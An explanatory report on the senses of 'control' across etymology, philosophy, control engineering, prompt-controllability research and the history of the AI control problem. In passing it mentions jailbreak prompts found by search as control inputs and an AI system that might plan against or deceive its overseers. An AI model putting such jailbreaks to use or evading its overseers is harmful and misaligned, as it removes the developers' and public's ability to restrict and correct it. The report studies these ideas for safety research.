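# What "control" means in control theory, AI safety and public debate

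## The word "control" and how to tell its senses apart

"Control" is one of the most common words in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), and its meaning depends on who is speaking. Engineers use it to mean keeping a machine's behaviour steady. AI safety researchers use it to mean keeping a capable system from doing harm, while lawyers and soldiers use it for the question of who may give orders. In everyday speech it can mean any of these. As a result, people can argue over whether AI is "under control" even when they agree on all the facts about it. They can also support the same slogan about human control while wanting different things.

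Suppose a company has trained an AI model that follows its instructions exactly and shuts down on request. Millions of people live with the effects, and none of them has any say over the instructions. An engineer at the company would call the model fully under control, but a citizen could reasonably reply that it is not under her control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a related case, in which a system faithful to its developer leaves its users with less control because it refuses instructions that conflict with its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the phrase "loss of control" for systems operating "outside of anyone's control", so neither case would count, because the developer still has control in both.

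In this report, an AI model is the trained program at the core of an AI product, the part that predicts, classifies or generates. An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks, for example by creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. Both definitions follow *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. Alignment means getting an AI to have the aims its makers or users intend. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.

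Alignment and control overlap but are not the same. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* treats alignment with the developer as sufficient, but not necessary, for keeping a system controllable. Strong safety measures might hold a system whose aims are bad, although researchers dispute whether that would work for highly capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses "control" even more narrowly, for the tools people apply after a system is in use, as opposed to the safety methods used to build it.

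### From the duplicate roll to command

The oldest sense of "control" has more to do with checking accounts than with power. Medieval Latin *contrarotulus* joins *contra*, against, and *rotulus*, a roll. It appears frequently in British sources from 1220, according to the Oxford English Dictionary's 2015 etymology, reproduced in the Languagehat blog post *Counter-Roll*. The counter-roll was a second copy of an account, which one official kept as a check on another. A treasurer and a second official each recorded the same receipts, so anyone who suspected a mistake or a theft could compare the two rolls.

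The Middle English Dictionary's entry *cǒuntrollen v* has an example from about 1310, from the household of Edward II, where a "contrerollour" had to counter-roll all the receipts of the treasurer of the wardrobe. A document of 1435 sets out how a fellowship of surgeons should collect money for charity. The masters and the man who went with them were each to have a book, "to counterolle ech othir". They were to check each other's records, not give each other orders.

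The senses of command and restraint developed later, apparently in small steps. Someone who can check an account can also test a statement, rebuke the person who made it, and supervise people at work. The historical dictionary entry *Control v* has quotations for all of these uses, including a statute of 1495 on persons "assigned to comptroll and oversee" others "in their werking". The quotation for command is older than the earliest one for rebuke, so this sequence is only a plausible reconstruction. Some quotations are also hard to classify. In 1451 a man named Yelverton "countrolled" one Prisot over some words he thought biased. The Middle English Dictionary lists this under restraint, but "rebuked" fits just as well.

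Two senses of "control" were in use by 1549, when the preacher Hugh Latimer asked who "comptrolleth" the devil in a prelate's parish while the prelate "comptrolleth" the mint. He meant restraining the devil and auditing the mint.

The Oxford editors, in the text that Languagehat reproduces, find that the senses of power and restraint did not become established in French until the late nineteenth century, and that French may have borrowed them from English. English still has the older meaning in "financial controller" and "passport control". The entry *Control* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) listed the duplicate register (already obsolete), restraint, authority, and the apparatus that works a machine under one noun.

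### Dennett's definition

In 1984, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for whether one thing controls another: A controls B if and only if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. The training card *What does "Meaningful Human Control" mean?*, meant for project teams at the UK Ministry of Defence, derives two conditions from this. A must have intentions about what B does and the ability to carry them out.

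The definition easily fits a person and a thermostat, because the thermostat's normal states are its settings and the person can choose any of them. It is harder to say whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature. A thermostat wired to a heater cannot cool the room on a hot afternoon, so it can reach only some of the room's usual states. A thermostat also probably doesn't want anything, although its setting could be treated as a want. Even then, the definition covers only getting B into a state, whereas a thermostat is meant to keep B there when somebody opens a window.

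By Dennett's definition, a rider who can make a horse walk, trot, turn and halt controls it, even if the horse has wants of its own, as long as the rider's prevail. But the definition depends on what counts as "normal states". If bolting in panic is normal for a horse, few riders have full control, because few can end a bolt at will. If bolting is abnormal, a rider can have full control of a horse that will one day throw him. Anyone who applies the definition to an AI agent must also decide which behaviour is normal, including behaviour that may not have appeared yet. A fenced paddock keeps the horse off the road but doesn't enable anyone to make it trot, so by this definition the fence gives its owner hardly any control. Yet most people would say that a horse in a paddock is under control, unlike one on the road.

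The employee example shows a different gap in the definition. A manager can get an employee to write a report or change desks, but her control covers only the job. She cannot make the employee sleep, vote or resign on demand, though these are also among the employee's normal states. A blackmailer might be able to drive the same employee into more states than she can. But the manager has a recognised right to decide, which the blackmailer lacks, and the definition does not account for rights.

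Later work has added to the definition without replacing it. The Ministry of Defence card, drawing on a 2022 book by Deane Baker, adds that control requires knowledge. A user who does not know that a device has an off switch, because nobody labelled it, does not control the device, even if a colleague who knows about the switch does. In a later lecture, *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) separated control from causation, using remote control and ballistic trajectories as examples. A gunner causes a shell's whole flight but cannot correct it after firing, whereas a drone pilot can correct the drone's course in flight.

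Control also comes in degrees. *The contours of control* measures it, roughly, by how often someone succeeds in carrying out an intention across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. By that measure, a model that has obeyed every instruction so far might still be poorly controlled if it would not obey in some ordinary situations.

### Six questions and five senses

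The problems with the thermostat, fence and blackmailer examples suggest that no single test will cover everything people mean by "control". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, collected definitions from several professions and found large differences. In a military definition, control is a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. In a management textbook, it is the process by which managers ensure that their staff carry out a strategy, and in an engineering definition, it is manipulating an input to make an output behave as desired. Definitions can vary even within one field. The cybernetics dictionary entry *Control*, from Principia Cybernetica Web, includes both choosing a system's inputs and placing a constraint on a variable.

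Six questions help to sort such uses. Who is in control? Chin and colleagues insist on this question because one group can control a situation in which another has lost control. Is the thing under control the AI system itself, or something people care about that the system affects, such as the food supply? What means of control are used? A steering wheel, a locked door and an audit work in different ways. What is the goal? What resistance does the controller face? It might be bad weather, a clumsy operator or an opponent who is trying to get free. Does success mean one good outcome, a steady record or a guarantee?

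Different answers yield five senses that matter for AI.

| Sense | Meaning | Plain example | It has failed when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control as regulation | Keeping a quantity near a target despite disturbances | Cruise control holding a car's speed on a hill | The speed drifts and does not return |
| Control as command | Being able to make something do what one wants, including stop | A rider turning and halting a horse | The horse bolts |
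| Control as restriction | Limiting what something can do or cause, whatever it wants | A fence around a bull | The bull gets out |
| Control as checking | Inspecting, verifying or auditing | A conductor looking at tickets | A forged ticket passes |
| Control as authority | Having the recognised right to the final say over a decision | A board's right to dismiss a chief executive | Someone else decides without it |

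The senses often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them, but any of them can be present while others are missing. The company in the opening example has command of its model. It also practises regulation if it measures how often the model gives harmful answers and adjusts the model whenever the rate rises (engineers call this use of measurement feedback). But an obedient model might be under no restriction, with open access to the internet and the company's bank account, because nobody saw a need for limits. If no outsider may inspect the model, the public lacks control in the sense of checking. The citizen's complaint is about authority, so she could accept everything the engineer tells her about obedience and off switches and still object.

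### Equivocation, verbal disputes and Chalmers's test

To equivocate is to use one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. For example, someone might argue that the model is under control, that a technology under control needs no new laws, and that the model therefore needs no new laws. The first premise is true if "control" means command by the company, but the second is plausible only if it means that public authorities already have the final say. Tom Stoneham, in *On Equivocation* (2003), argues that the fault in such arguments is a failure to persuade, not a flaw of logic. That fits this example, because the argument is valid if "control" keeps either meaning throughout, but one of the premises then loses its support.

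In a verbal dispute, two people use a word in different senses, rather than two premises of an argument. The disagreement disappears once both sides replace the word with what they mean by it. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

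Most cases are less clear, and for these Chalmers proposes a procedure. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree on and that is part of their original dispute. A rough test of "part" is whether reasonable people who settled the new sentence would thereby settle the old one. If the two sides find such a sentence, their dispute was at least partly about the world or about values; otherwise, it was about the word. If their disagreement over the new sentence might also be about a word, they ban that word too and repeat the procedure.

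Banning a word doesn't work if the word is so basic that the issue can't be stated without it, as might happen with "good" in a language that had no other moral term. "Control" is not that basic, but anyone who bans it should watch for substitutes. The blogger tsvibt (2022) listed related words, including "steer", "govern", "regulate", "reins", "helm" and "rudder", and a dispute can easily move from one to another.

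Suppose the engineer and the citizen disagree over the sentence "this model is under control". Asked to restate their views without the word "control", the engineer says, "It does what we tell it, and it stops when we tell it to." The citizen says, "Nobody outside the company can decide what it is told." If each accepts the other's sentence and they have nothing left to dispute, their disagreement was verbal. But the citizen may doubt that the model would really stop if stopping ruined a task it was pursuing. That disagreement is about how the model behaves, and an experiment could provide evidence. Or the engineer may hold that outsiders should have no say, in which case they disagree about who ought to decide, and no experiment on the model will help. As Chalmers points out, whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it and what they already agree on, as well as on the sentence.

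Many real disputes are partly about what a word means and partly about substance. The textbook chapter *Part Two* introduces ambiguity with Abraham Lincoln's parable of a shepherd who drives a wolf from a sheep's throat. The sheep thanks the shepherd as a liberator, while the wolf denounces him as the destroyer of liberty. Lincoln observed that the two have no agreed definition of "liberty", but they would still disagree about whether the wolf may eat the sheep even if neither used the word.

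Chalmers suggests approaching questions of the form "what is X?" by numbering the rival meanings, X1 and X2, and asking what the parties think of each. The five senses of control can be used this way. They also help with what he calls verbal agreement, where parties seem to agree only because they mean different things by the same word. For example, two governments might both sign a sentence about keeping AI under human control when one means an off switch and the other means a right of inspection.

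Chalmers allows that words still matter a good deal in laws, contracts and promises, and wherever a word carries approval or blame, as "torture" and "terrorism" do. If a statute requires a hospital's AI system to remain under human control, a court may have to decide whether a doctor was in control of the system when she could have overruled it but never looked at its output.

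## Control as feedback in engineering and cybernetics

Control engineers use feedback to make machines and processes behave as intended while conditions change. This is control as regulation, in which each correction depends on the gap between a measured result and a target. Control theory, the mathematics behind the engineering, also has an exact counterpart to control as command, called "controllability". AI researchers have borrowed both ideas, and this causes some of the confusion over controlling AI, because a system can do well by either measure and still be unsafe or outside human control.

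### Governors and moderators

A steam engine in a mill speeds up when workers disconnect one of the machines it drives, and slows down when they connect another. James Watt's governor corrects these changes without an attendant. Two balls hang from arms on a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, and rods attached to them partly close the steam valve until the engine slows. If it slows too much, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

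The physicist James Clerk Maxwell gave such devices a mathematical theory in *On Governors* (1868). He defined a governor as a part of a machine that keeps the machine's speed nearly uniform despite changes in driving power or resistance. Following a remark by the engineer C. W. Siemens, he distinguished true governors from what he called moderators, which add resistance in proportion to how far the speed is above normal. If V is the normal speed, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the moderator, the machine settles at a speed of V + (P − R)/F. More power therefore means a permanently higher speed, although a strong moderator keeps the increase small. By this account, Watt's device was a moderator rather than a true governor.

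In a true governor, a change of speed sets a separate piece moving. This piece keeps adding resistance while the machine runs too fast and keeps removing it while the machine runs too slowly. It can stop only when the speed is back at V, so there is no lasting error.

Maxwell also explained why a governor can make matters worse. A governor built by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had adjustments for its regulating power. Turning them up made the regulation faster and faster, until the governor began to dance and the main shaft to jerk. Maxwell treated any disturbance as a sum of motions, each of which either grows or dies away, and a good governor needs all of them to die away. For Jenkin's design, this gave the condition

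(F/M + Y/B) × (Y/B) > G/B

where M and B measure the inertia of the machine and of the governor's moving piece, F is the governor's sensitivity to speed, G is the braking it applies for each unit of its own movement, and Y is the drag on that movement. If the brake is too strong for the drag, the oscillations grow. The remedy was to hang a weight in thick liquid, which increases Y. This mattered for precise work: according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, physicists needed the governor to control a spinning coil when they determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance.

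### A heated room

Engineers now use the same terms for all such systems. The plant is the thing they want to influence, such as the engine or a room. The controller sets the plant's input, the target (or set point) is the value the plant's output should have, and a disturbance is anything else that pushes the output off target. In a closed loop, the controller's next action depends on a measurement of the result. An open loop uses no such measurement, as with a heater that runs on a timer whatever the temperature.

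A simple heating system shows the difference. Suppose a room at temperature T loses heat at a rate of k(T − T_out), where T_out is the temperature outside and k depends on the walls. A thermostat measures the room and sets the heater's output to K(T_set − T), where T_set is the target and K is the strength of the response. The room settles where heat lost equals heat supplied, which gives

T = (K·T_set + k·T_out)/(K + k)

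Let k be 1, K be 9 and the target 20 degrees. When it is 0 outside, the heater supplies 18 units and the room settles at 18 degrees. When it is −10 outside, feedback raises the heater's output to 27 units and the room settles at 17 degrees. A heater fixed at 18 units would also keep the room at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, but at −10 the room would fall to 8.

The closed loop still never reaches 20 degrees. Its heat output depends on the shortfall, so with no shortfall there would be no heat. This makes the loop a moderator in Maxwell's sense. Raising K to 99 reduces the shortfall to 0.2 degrees when it is 0 degrees outside. A thermostat that kept increasing the heat for as long as the room was below 20 degrees would remove the shortfall, much as a true governor removes the error in an engine's speed.

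No part of this loop evaluates the target. If someone sets it to 35 by mistake, the room settles at 31.5 when it is 0 outside, and the regulation is as good as before. Somebody outside the loop has to decide whether 20 is right for a sick child or for a room of stored apples.

### Wiener's steersman

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on predicting the flight of aircraft, so that anti-aircraft gunners could aim where a plane would be when the shell arrived. A pilot flew the target and a gunner was often part of the aiming system, so Wiener and Bigelow had to describe people in order to describe the machine.

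Wiener and Bigelow concluded that voluntary movement depends on feedback. Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, gives the example of picking up a pencil. Hardly anyone knows which muscles this takes, but the nervous system gets a constant report of how far the pencil is from being picked up, and the movement reduces that distance. If the theory was right, too much feedback should make a person overshoot, as an overactive governor does. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness had that effect. He answered at once that patients with "purpose tremor", which often follows an injury to the cerebellum, swing wildly when they reach for something.

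Engineers had long used feedback in governors, thermostats and ships' steering engines. *The Birth of Cybernetics* says the new field began by extending this idea as far as possible, to animals and intentional action. In 1947 Wiener and his colleagues named the field cybernetics, from the Greek for "steersman". The name was partly a tribute to Maxwell's paper on governors, since "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of the same Greek word.

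Wiener's account of feedback covers both parts of steering, giving an order and holding a course. It also shows why a controller can work with only a rough knowledge of the plant. If a motor multiplies its input by A, and a fraction λ of the output is subtracted from the input, the whole system multiplies its input by A/(1 + λA). With A at 100 and λ at 0.1, that comes to about 9.1. If the motor loses half its strength and A falls to 50, the figure is still about 8.3, a drop of less than a tenth.

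Delay limits how strongly a feedback system can correct errors. Wiener finds that when corrections always arrive a fixed time late, the system is stable only if each correction is smaller than the error that prompted it. Suppose a room is 4 degrees too warm and each late correction is half the size of the last error. The error then runs 4, −2, 1, −0.5 and dies out. If each correction is one and a half times the last error, the error runs 4, −6, 9, −13.5, and the heating system becomes the main cause of the temperature swings.

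Feedback corrects a system's actions but not its purpose, and in 1960 Wiener warned about this limitation in machines.

### Ashby and requisite variety

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby used the law of requisite variety to answer how many different responses a regulator needs. The Cybernetics Society quotes the law in its "picturesque" form, "only variety can destroy variety".

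In a hypothetical room with very thin walls, the temperature is the outside temperature plus the change made by heating or cooling. The weather has four states, the equipment has four settings, and the target is 20 degrees.

| Outside | Strong heat (+20) | Mild heat (+10) | Off | Cooling (−10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **20** | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 | 30 | **20** | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 40 | 30 | **20** | 10 |
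| 30 | 50 | 40 | 30 | **20** |

Every column contains four different temperatures, so with equipment fixed on one setting, the room has a different temperature in each kind of weather. A regulator needs all four settings to produce 20 every time. With only "strong heat" and "off", it can at best limit the room to two temperatures, 20 and 30, because four disturbances divided by two responses leave at least two outcomes.

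Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes this as a subtraction, which is equivalent if one measures variety in logarithms. The variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances, minus the variety of responses, minus a constant for buffering. Thick walls are a buffer because they reduce the effect of the weather before the regulator acts.

Ashby's law of requisite variety sets the minimum number of responses a regulator needs, but meeting it doesn't guarantee success. A system with four heat settings could have enough responses and still be useless on a hot day. The regulator must also match the right response to each disturbance, which requires information. Ashby and Roger Conant extended this in 1970 with the theorem that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". "Model" is meant in a weak sense, so a thermostat qualifies if its settings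 correspond correctly to the states of the room, even though it contains nothing like a description of the room.

The responses a regulator needs also depend on which outcomes it has to hold steady. The regulator in the table needs no response to a change in the colour of the curtains, because that has no effect on the temperature. Later attempts to prove from Ashby's law that people cannot control an AI more capable than themselves therefore depend heavily on what the people are trying to hold steady.

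### Kalman's controllability

Regulation keeps a system at a target, whereas controllability concerns whether the available inputs could get it there. *Introduction and definition of controllability* traces the concept to a 1960 paper by the engineer Rudolf Kalman. Gilbert (1963) quotes Kalman's definition: a system is controllable if "some control action" can bring it from any initial state to any desired state in a finite time.

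Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes a system's "state" as the least information about its past needed to predict how that past affects its future. For a cart on a track, the state is its position and speed. Position alone isn't enough, because a moving cart and a parked cart at the same point have different futures.

A short test determines whether a linear system, in which effects add up, is controllable. In today's notation, the state x changes at a rate of Ax + Bu, where u is the input, the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and the matrix B describes where the input acts. The product AB describes how the input's direct effects go on to change the state. If the state consists of n numbers, the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B are placed side by side to form one larger matrix. The system is controllable exactly when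 this matrix has rank n, meaning that n of its columns point in independent directions.

When someone pushes a cart along a frictionless track, the push changes the cart's speed, so B is (0, 1), with position listed first. The speed then changes the position, so AB is (1, 0). These two vectors are independent, so the matrix [B AB] has rank 2. Pushing and braking at the right moments can therefore bring the cart to any position at any speed.

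Suppose two identical rooms share one heater. Heat raises both temperatures equally, so B is (1, 1). Both rooms cool at the same rate, so AB is (−1, −1), which lies along the same line, and the rank is 1. If one room starts out warmer than the other, the gap shrinks at the same rate whatever the heater does. Someone who wants the bedroom at 16 and the study at 21 therefore needs a second heater or a door to open.

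The mathematics changes if the rooms differ. *2019 Linear System Lecture 3* (2019) gives equations for two identical tanks with one input, and for a pair in which the second tank empties twice as fast. If the tanks are treated as rooms, the second pair has B = (1, 1) and AB = (−1, −2), so the matrix [B AB] has rank 2 and the system is controllable.

But a system can be controllable in Kalman's sense even if its owner cannot regulate it as she would like. A heater running steadily can hold the faster-cooling room only half as far above the outside temperature as the other room. The rooms can reach any other combination of temperatures momentarily, but cannot stay there. Kalman's definition also allows negative inputs, which here would mean cooling. If both rooms start at the outside temperature, a heater that cannot cool will never make them equally warm, because the faster-cooling room always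 stays cooler.

Kalman's definition resembles Dennett's, but it does not mention a controller's wants or abilities. It requires only that a suitable input exists, whether or not anyone knows what it is or has the right to use it. The definition also does not rank the states, so being able to bring the cart to the end of the track at full speed counts towards its controllability as much as being able to stop it gently.

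A companion concept, observability, concerns what an observer can work out from a system's outputs. Kalman proved that for linear systems, the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely controllable and completely observable. Two systems can respond identically to every test pulse even though only one of them is stable. A tester who only supplies inputs and reads outputs may therefore miss something important, such as instability, however many tests they run.

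### Two reversals

Engineers sometimes use "control" in a sense opposite to that of lawyers and AI safety researchers. Automatic control removes the human operator. Nobody tends the damper once a thermostat is working, and an engineer regards this as an improvement in control. A rule that requires "human control" of an AI system instead keeps a person in a process that could run without one.

Wiener describes feedback systems with and without a human element. His thermostat works without one, but his railway signal tower has a signalman who sets signals and switches with levers. The signalman cannot assume that his orders have taken effect, because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm, so a telltale in the tower shows the actual position of each switch and signal. The levers also interlock, which prevents him from choosing some of the more disastrous combinations.

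Putting a person into a control loop has a drawback by engineering standards, because people react slowly and a late correction can feed an oscillation. But a person may also notice that the target is wrong. An engineer and a lawmaker may agree about both effects and still disagree about whether a particular system needs an operator, in which case they disagree about more than the meaning of "control". The engineering sense also leaves out much of what the public means by the word. Chin and colleagues point out that a school teacher or a political party can be "in control" without the physical interventions that engineering definitions require.

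In the other reversal, the AI itself is the controller. In reinforcement learning, an AI agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) calls the version that learns while in operation a counterpart to feedback control. In this picture, the plant is the world around the agent. "The control problem" in reinforcement learning accordingly means finding the best policy, as opposed to "the prediction problem" of estimating how well a given policy will do.

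In AI safety, "the control problem" is how people can keep command of an AI more capable than they are, so the agent is the thing to be controlled rather than the controller. Someone who reads that a laboratory has made progress on control in reinforcement learning might mistake this for good news about safety, when it means that agents have become better at getting results in the world.

| Setting | Controller | Plant | Input |
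|---|---|---|---|
| Home heating | Thermostat | Room | Heat |
| Reinforcement learning | AI agent | The agent's surroundings | The agent's actions |
| Research on prompting | Whoever writes the prompt | Language model | Prompt |
| AI safety | Developers and overseers | AI agent | Training, instructions, shutdown |

### Prompts as control inputs

A language model is an AI model that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats such a model as a plant, with the prompt as its control input and all the text so far as its state. This plant is unusual compared with a cart or a room because its state gets longer with every step, and each new token comes from either the user or the model, never both.

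An output is reachable from a given starting text if some prompt makes the model produce it. The researchers excluded the trivial solution in which the user types the output. They call a model controllable if every possible output is reachable from every starting text. They could not check this directly, so they took a sample of starting texts and target outputs and measured how often some prompt of at most k tokens could produce the target.

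"What's the Magic Word?" took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for short prompts that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely next one. Prompts of up to ten tokens could do this for the article's actual next token at least 97% of the time in all three models tested (Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b). For the 75 tokens that the model rated most likely, they could do it at least 85% of the time. When targets were chosen uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary, the figure for Falcon-7b dropped to 46%, though some of the least likely tokens still became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

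These figures are for 2023 models and single tokens, and steering a conversation or an agent's plan is a very different task. They are also lower bounds, because a search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit on what prompts can do to the output of self-attention, the component through which tokens in a language model influence one another. If the fixed text moves that output too far from the desired one, no prompt of k tokens can correct it, and the limit on what the prompt can correct grows in proportion to k. *When control meets large language models* (2026) restates this result and the definitions behind it.

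In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked the more practical question of whether a user can get what she asks for in an ordinary dialogue. In one experiment, they requested stories with a formality between 0 and 1, scored each story with a separate program, and told the model whether the story was too formal or too informal. They counted a level of formality as controllable if the model could reach it from at least 90% of conversation openings. Without examples in the prompt, none of three small models covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

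The models often overshot, much like Jenkin's governor, becoming far too casual after a complaint about formality. Being able to produce every level of formality also did not mean that a model would produce the one requested. In a test without examples, a model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. Image generators had similar trouble. When asked for a specific number of objects between 0 and 20, the best of them typically missed by three or four.

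Cheng and colleagues conclude that controllability is fragile and depends heavily on the task. This is compatible with the 97% figure from 2023 because the two studies measured different things. Bhargava's group searched for any prompt that worked, however strange, and one success was enough. Cheng's group sampled from a stock of ordinary requests and ignored results that came up too rarely. Their method has a statistical guarantee. With ten possible outcomes, for example, 104 sampled inputs are enough to be 95% sure of seeing every outcome that at least 5% of inputs produce. The guarantee holds for any model, but only for the kind of input the tester sampled.

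The rare inputs may be the ones that matter for safety. Bhargava's group found its longer prompts with a search method from earlier work on "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent. In control theory, such a prompt is a successful control input. A model that any user could steer to any output would be fully controllable, and it would also write nerve agent instructions for anyone who found the right prompt. The developer wants to make some outputs unreachable for the public while keeping the ability to change the model itself. Control as command therefore calls for a larger set of reachable outputs than control as restriction does. Calling a model controllable is useful only if one specifies whose inputs count and which outputs matter.

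### Proposals to base AI safety on control theory

Two 2025 papers urge AI researchers to make more use of this engineering tradition. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that much alignment work consists of observations about particular models, without the formal guarantees that engineers expect for other technologies. Perrier also finds that nobody has a clear account of how different safeguards interact. He proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from computing hardware through training and behaviour to public policy. For each layer, researchers would state what they can measure, what they can change, and what they can guarantee for the layer above.

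Ullrich and colleagues propose a new discipline called "data control", but they are cautious about borrowing the existing mathematics. Control theory developed around systems that engineers could describe with equations, whereas a trained network's behaviour is implicit in its data and parameters. Many AI systems are also fixed mappings from inputs to outputs, so the usual concept of stability, a return to rest after a disturbance, does not directly apply to them. The researchers would therefore redefine stability, robustness and sensitivity for different classes of AI system before trying to guarantee any of them.

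Both proposals have some solid support. Ullrich and colleagues cite predictive safety filters, which use a model of a physical system to check whether a learning program's proposed action would lead to a dangerous state, and can override that action. This works best when the AI is the controller and the plant is a car or a robot arm, because engineers understand the physics of those machines, and it is much harder when the AI itself is the plant.

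One difficulty is that the controller needs a model of the system. In Perrier's toy example, each training step changes a network's parameters by a chosen amount plus noise, and a safety score is a weighted sum of the parameters plus more noise. The controller knows the weights in that sum and keeps the score near a target. Nobody knows such weights for a real network, and the true relation is far from a simple sum, although an approximation of this kind might hold for small changes. Feedback can work with a rough model, as Wiener's motor shows, but there the engineer at least knew which way the output would move. Perrier responds to the charge that his programme is infeasible by proposing stochastic control, which represents uncertainty as probabilities. That helps if the probabilities are about right, but they are least reliable in situations unlike any in training.

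The state also has to be measurable, at least indirectly. A developer can measure every parameter of her own model exactly, but she can't tell from them whether the model will follow instructions in a situation she hasn't tried. Perrier acknowledges that researchers can only partly observe the states in the middle layers of his stack, and suggests estimating them with the methods navigators use to infer a position from noisy readings. Those methods require a known link between the reading and the thing inferred. A toxicity score may be a poor guide to what an agent would do with access to a bank account, even though it is a fair guide to toxic language.

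The plant might also plan against the controller, which cold weather doesn't do to a thermostat. Robust control, a branch of the theory designed for uncertainty, can guarantee performance against the worst disturbance within a stated bound, including a hostile one, but somebody has to know the bound. Perrier suggests game theory for systems that might deceive their overseers. This is reasonable, but a game-theoretic analysis needs some account of the opponent's possible moves and goals, which the overseers may not know.

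Wiener faced a version of this problem with his anti-aircraft predictor. The pilot would zigzag once the first shell burst, and Wiener thought the chance of hitting him would be poor if he could do so with the freedom and cunning of a good poker player. Prediction was worth attempting because the pilot had much less freedom than that. Turning too sharply would make him black out or break up the plane, the controls took time to act, and a frightened man was likely to fall back on his training. An AI agent has no airframe to restrict it, so any comparable limits would have to come from its permissions, its hardware and the software around it, and they would hold only as long as the agent could not change them.

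## The control problem: keeping command of a more capable machine

The worry that people might lose command of more capable machines is older than the phrase "the control problem". In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", the mathematician Alan Turing assumed, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. He said that they would not die, that they could improve their thinking by talking to each other, and that they would soon surpass human abilities. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes his conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control."

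Turing was borrowing from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a society has banned advanced machines. By "take control" he meant that machines would take the position people now hold. In a BBC broadcast the same year he considered a milder case, in which people keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. People would still be in command, but he thought they would feel greatly humbled as a species. Turing was fond of irony, and scholars disagree about how seriously he meant any of this.

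### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener took up Butler's prophecy in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He disputed a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also disputed the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain open to human interference.

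1. A learning machine can do things its designer did not foresee, and can outperform the designer.
2. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task.
3. To stop a machine in time, people need to know what it is doing, as well as having some means of stopping it.
4. A machine pursues the purpose its makers gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind.
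5. So if people cannot intervene in time, they had better be sure they gave the machine the purpose they really want.

Wiener's evidence for the claim about learning came from checkers. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to features such as captured pieces and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have fitted the wins best. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs were clearly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them, though at chess machines were still only fair amateurs. He concluded that learning programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

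That is a strange use of "control". The programmer could not foresee the program's moves or beat it, but he could switch it off whenever he liked and it could not prevent this, so he had lost very little command over it. The checkers program supports Wiener's claim that a machine can surprise and outplay its maker, but it doesn't show that anyone would have trouble stopping one.

Wiener relied here on his theory of feedback. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he gets no signals from his limbs about their position. Someone who has an off switch but no information is in a similar state. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. This can happen even if the factory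 isn't especially clever and doesn't work faster than a person can think, because the stock only has to build up faster than news of the problem reaches the owner.

The factory also shows that the purpose people give a machine can differ from what they want, since the owner wanted profit but asked for bottles. Wiener's grimmer example was a machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles. It could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival.

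The argument depends on both a badly chosen purpose and a failure to intervene. An owner who reads his sales figures every morning can stop a badly programmed factory after losing a day's bottles. A machine that nobody can stop is not harmful for that reason alone if its makers chose its purpose well. It is like the gunner's shell in Dennett's example, which cannot be corrected after firing but was aimed at the right target.

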